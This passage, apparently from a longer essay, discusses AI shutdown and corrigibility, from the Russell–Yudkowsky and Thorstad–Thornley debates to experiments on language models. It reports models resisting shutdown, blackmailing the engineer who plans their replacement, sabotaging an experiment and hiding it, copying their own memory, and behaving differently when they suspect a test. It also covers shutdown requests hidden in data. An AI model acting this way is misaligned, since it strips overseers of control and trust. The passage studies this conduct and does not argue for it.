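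The AI may stop deferring before it has finished learning, because if it can foresee that it will eventually know enough to act alone, it already has a reason to avoid being shut down. Arbital's page discusses making the AI believe that it can't learn the right answer by watching people. But the AI defers only because it thinks people's behaviour reflects the right answer, so removing that belief also removes its reason to defer. If nothing can settle the question, the AI will pursue the average of the remaining candidate answers as though that were a fixed goal.

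The designers would like an AI that expects its own reasoning about its goal to go wrong however much evidence it has, and that treats people's attempts to stop it as a sign that this has happened. Arbital's page compares this to Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which an excellent predictor has told you that Death will be waiting in whichever city you choose. Some decision theories can represent such a situation, but nobody has turned this into a working design.

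Russell replied to the objection in an exchange that Astral Codex Ten published, arguing that the paperclip AI is certain of something false because its designers must have given zero probability to every goal that doesn't involve paperclips. A sensible design would start with a much broader range of possibilities. If that range excluded what people value but included something 0.1 per cent different, people would still get at least 99.9 per cent of what they could have had, which is probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

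He also pointed out that staying on to observe people is itself a plan. The AI might be using scarce resources or blocking a railway line while it observes, so it also has a reason to ask permission to observe, unless it is sure that doing so is harmless.

Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops exploring when it no longer expects to find useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any learning rule anyone can currently state would by then have settled on something far from human values. If somebody did find a rule that worked, the resulting AI would do what is good for people without supervision. But it still wouldn't let its builders correct the rule, so any mistake in it would be permanent.

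The blogger says the main disagreement is whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence can correct. Carey's sign error, which takes only one slip by a programmer, is a small example. If the true answer is among the AI's candidates and the evidence leads to it, the AI may well be right when it refuses to stop, and people have little need of a stop button. They need one if the designers have made a mistake they don't know about, because uncertainty within a faulty model doesn't protect against that. Yudkowsky therefore has the better argument about shutdown as a last resort. Russell's points are stronger for an earlier stage, when the AI still has a lot to learn from people and its plans may harm them.

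### What a request changes

Thorstad defends inference from requests without relying on a theorem that the agent will always defer. He disputes Thornley's result that an agent will try to prevent people from pressing the shutdown button if it prefers the outcome of staying on to the outcome of shutting down. Thorstad objects that this describes the agent's preferences before anyone has asked it to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk than leave it, but would rather drop it once he tells it to. An agent can likewise prefer to keep running in general and prefer to shut down when people ask.

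Thorstad adds an earlier step to Thornley's model, in which a human may ask the agent to shut down. The request makes the agent more confident that somebody will press the shutdown button. More importantly, it gives the agent reason to expect a worse outcome if it carries on, because people are more likely to ask when something is about to go badly wrong. Since a catastrophe would do so much harm, even a small increase in its probability can make shutting down the better choice.

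An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that carrying on is normally worth 1 to people but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a catastrophe worth −1,000. Before any request, carrying on has an expected value of about 0.9. People ask for a shutdown in 90 per cent of the cases that are heading for catastrophe and in 1 per cent of the others. A request raises the chance of catastrophe to only about 0.9 per cent, but it lowers the expected value of carrying on to about −7.9. The agent should therefore shut down, even though it is still more than 99 per cent sure that its plan is safe.

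The result depends on how the agent thinks people behave. If it believes people request a shutdown half the time when nothing is wrong, a request raises the chance of catastrophe to only about 1 in 5,500. Continuing is then worth about 0.8, so the agent ignores the request. People can make a request more informative by saying how serious the danger is, as Thorstad suggests, provided they don't exaggerate every time.

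Thorstad's second argument doesn't rely on evidence about harm. Thornley assumes that the agent doesn't care whether it has interfered with the button, only what happens afterwards. An agent that respects people's preferences will care about the interference itself once they have asked it to shut down. It may be willing to prevent a shutdown that nobody has requested, but preventing a requested one would mean defying people, even if the later consequences were the same. The agent therefore has a reason to obey even after it has learnt everything it can about what is good for people. This makes the argument a better answer to fully updated deference than the first one, but only if designers can make the agent care about respecting requests.

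Thorstad argues that anyone who thinks catastrophic agents would be hard to shut down must show that an agent would be badly confused about what people want, or largely unconcerned with it, even after people had emphatically told it to stop. Thornley argues that it would be hard to build agents that always do what people want. Thorstad thinks this falls well short of what is needed, because an agent can sometimes fail to do what people want, as his dog does, without being a danger to them.

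This is a fair criticism of arguments that an agent will resist shutdown catastrophically because it is imperfectly obedient. An agent with a rough but sound sense of what harms people has good reason to take an urgent shutdown request seriously. But an agent can still misjudge the request, as Carey's robot does when an error in its values makes the most important request look like a mistake. Designers who can't rule out such errors need a shutdown mechanism that works without the agent's agreement.

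## What language models do with signs of a coming shutdown

Today's language models are trained on text and with rewards for completing tasks and following instructions, rather than built to maximise a sum of V and B. They usually read about a coming shutdown in a warning, an email or a message from an operator. Experiments can show whether they stop and what makes them more likely to, but it is harder to tell whether a model that stops has worked out what people want.

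### A warning in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026), whose experiment Thorstad examines in detail, gave thirteen models a series of maths problems to fetch and solve. Partway through, each model learnt that its next request for a problem would shut it down. A run counted as resistance if the model still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 per cent of runs.

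Instructions made a large difference. When the prompt told models to comply with a shutdown, GPT-5's rate of resistance fell to zero and o3's to 2 per cent, but Grok 4's was still 72 per cent. Telling Grok 4 to comply even if this interrupted its task lowered its rate only to 67 per cent. Its rate fell to 2 per cent when the prompt gave the shutdown instruction priority over all others.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, by Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025), repeated the test with a stricter measure, under which a model complied only if it immediately made the request that would shut it down. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro went through 1,000 runs of each version:

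| Version of the test | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| The prompt says that a shutdown may come and the model must comply | 84% |
| The prompt also says that shutdown takes precedence, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but the model will be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| No advance instruction, but the shutdown comes after the task is finished | 100% |

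OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions. Thorstad takes the fourth row to show that giving models a reason for the shutdown removes their resistance. But the reason was added to instructions that had already raised compliance to 100 per cent, so the experiment doesn't show what a reason would do by itself. The threat of replacement didn't bring the resistance back.

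These results suggest that the models were mainly resolving conflicting orders. When Gemini failed to comply despite the advance instruction, its written reasoning was about finishing the task or saving its progress. A model faced with two conflicting orders has to infer which one matters more to the user, but it does so from the prompt alone, and it doesn't need to infer this if the prompt ranks the orders.

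A commenter under the Google DeepMind post thought the models had recognised that avoiding shutdown helps with many goals, but that they gave explicit instructions more weight. Someone who replied accepted that the models might reason this way about the task in hand, but saw no evidence that they had a general tendency to preserve themselves. The commenter's worry is reasonable even if the reply is right, because nobody can write an instruction for every situation where people might want a model to stop. A model that could infer people's wishes would need fewer instructions.

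### Emails about a replacement

In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, models learnt from a company's emails that they were going to be replaced. In one scenario, the emails also revealed that the person planning the shutdown was having an affair. According to Fortune (2025), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 per cent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent.

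The emails are a precursor in the sense used earlier, and strong evidence that somebody wants the model off. tailcalled's agent would shut down on such evidence, whereas these models used it to resist. But the scenario gave them few options besides accepting replacement or doing harm. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), which reviews the results for all 16 models, suggests that this lack of options may have prompted problem-solving rather than self-preservation.

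Claude Opus 4's behaviour also varied with whether it thought the situation was real. In the 2025 experiment, it blackmailed in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it stated that the scenario was real and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it called the scenario a test (figures cited in Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *SurvAIval*).

### Test or real

A model can look for evidence about whether it is in a test or in real use, just as it can look for evidence about whether people want it to stop or continue. An agent should act differently depending on what people want, but it should behave the same way in a test, where its actions have no consequences outside the experiment, as it does in real use. Otherwise its test results are a poor guide to what it will do.

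The two questions are hard to separate in practice because a shutdown request can itself look like part of a test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) had two language models rate, from 0 to 1, how much some recorded sessions with real software developers looked like tests. The average rose from 0.43 to 0.79 when the record included a shutdown request and the model's response. In Google DeepMind's experiment, Gemini considered whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply. That share was 89 per cent when the prompt had told it in advance to comply. A model that takes tests less seriously could therefore ignore a genuine request because it looks like a test.

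The gap between 55.1 and 6.5 per cent doesn't prove that believing in a test makes a model behave better. Claude itself said which kind of situation it was in, and whatever led it to blackmail may also have led it to call the scenario real. Later evidence is mixed:

- *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work in which changing a model's internal sense of being tested altered its behaviour, in different directions for different models.
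- In *SayDo* (2026), which includes tests of models controlling robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous runs when it suspected a test and in 39 per cent when it did not.
- Zhang and colleagues found that telling models they were in an evaluation reduced self-preserving behaviour only from 68 to 60 per cent.

Work cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition appear to be separate abilities. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested. Models can also be misinformed about whether their environment is real. Anthropic reports four incidents in which Claude had been told it was in a simulation but had access to the open internet.

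### Newer models

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, and they looked for new failures. In one scenario, a model working as a research assistant had objected to an experiment, and the project's leader had told it that the decision was final. In this role, Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this in 11 of them. It had read the leader's messages, which made the team's wishes clear, so better inference about those wishes would not have prevented the sabotage.

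Zhang and colleagues' own benchmark requires more inference, because the model has to work out from the facts what the person it works for needs. In each of its 142 scenarios, a simulated human leaves the model to make a decision about itself, such as whether to accept a shutdown, hand its work to a replacement or give up access to a system. Across 6,944 runs of 15 models, the model acted to prevent, delay or reverse the change to itself 26.4 per cent of the time. In 70 per cent of those runs, the person did not get the outcome they needed.

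The rates ranged from 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 also had some of the lowest rates, but Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had a rate of 61 per cent. The strongest recent models can therefore do well on this test, though not all recent models do.

Claude Haiku 5.5 handed the decision back to the human in 43 per cent of the runs that counted against it. Zhang and colleagues classify this as delay, because the human had already delegated it, but they accept that handing the decision back can be reasonable. An agent that is unsure what people want has good reason to ask them. The simulated human stays silent after delegating the decision, so the benchmark can't show whether an answer would have changed what the model did.

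Models also resisted on other people's behalf. When a coding assistant had to uninstall itself and delete its memory, models resisted in 10 per cent of runs, and in 54 per cent when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes. Telling the human about the notes would have been enough, but many models kept or copied the memory instead. The models may have guessed correctly that people would want the notes, but they didn't let people decide.

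*得知将被关停后，OpenAI内部模型曾考虑实现自我重启* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports a similar case involving a model that OpenAI was using internally. The model, which was working as a researcher's assistant, read in a Slack conversation that a system update would shut it down. It considered arranging its own restart, which resembles the loophole tailcalled found in B, but dropped the idea. Instead it saved handover notes, warned the researcher and asked for a missing access key, then moved itself to the new environment. Marcus Williams, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that this was not misalignment, but that models which prepare for a shutdown could make other failures more serious. The shutdown was a side effect of the update, so the model may have been right to infer that the researcher wanted it to keep working. Its warning also gave the researcher a chance to object.

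### Checking whether a request is genuine

Biyani and colleagues came closest to testing whether models look for evidence about a request. They inserted shutdown requests into records of unfinished programming work and let seven models check whether each request carried a trusted operator's signature. In 63,000 trials, the models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one benchmark, 3.6 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2, and 1.4 per cent in recorded developer sessions. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest rate of any model, 11.7 per cent on Terminal-Bench 2.

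These rates depend heavily on the test. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed to comply in at most 8.5 per cent of these trials in each of the three sets. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*, reports that an audit by the Beijing company Concordia AI found that a version of the same model, run without added guardrails, interfered with shutdown in 40 per cent of relevant tests.

In a smaller experiment without the signature check, Biyani and colleagues delivered the same request in two ways. It said that a human overseer had asked for an emergency halt. Sometimes it reached the model directly, and sometimes it was buried in a file or other data that the model read while working, where the right response was to ignore it:

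| Model | Stopped after a direct request | Stopped after the same words in data |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 81% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 47% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 100% | 38% |
| Kimi K3 | 100% | 16% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96% | 3% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 82% | 0% |

Every model stopped more often after the direct request than after the buried one, so the response depended on where the words appeared as well as on their content. This is better evidence of inference than the maths experiments provide, because the request itself stays the same. It is still limited, because there were only 32 buried requests per model, and models that didn't stop mostly carried on working, so they may have overlooked the request rather than judged it to be false.

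On Terminal-Bench, 39 per cent of the responses that failed to comply called the request suspicious, but few of those models checked its signature, even though doing so could have settled the matter. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol checked in only 7 per cent of trials and almost always stopped. By the earlier account of the value of information, a model that would stop whatever the result has no reason to check. Claude Fable 5 checked in 83 per cent of trials and stopped in 94 per cent, which might mean that its decision depended on the result. But every request reminded models that they could check. Every completed check on the two benchmarks also confirmed the signature, so the trials do not show what Fable would have done if a check had failed.

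In the developer sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to comply followed a successful check. Some of the models may not have meant to resist. In 18.5 per cent of the failures for which the researchers could assign a reason, the model agreed to stop but chose the command to postpone the shutdown.

No study has yet measured whether a model seeks evidence of what people want because its choice depends on the answer. Researchers would have to vary both the result of the check and how much the model would lose by choosing wrongly. As in the earlier examples, a model that seeks evidence to make its decision should accept a small loss to get conclusive evidence, however much it would lose by stopping by mistake. It should accept that loss for a weak sign only if it would lose fairly little by stopping by mistake. A model that checks by habit, or because the prompt suggests it, would not show this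 pattern.

The experiment would also have to let models influence the people they are learning about, because an agent with a reason to seek evidence may also have a reason to provoke it. Biyani and colleagues' test starts only when the operator requests a shutdown. They point out that a model would score as fully compliant if it manipulated its operator into never requesting one.
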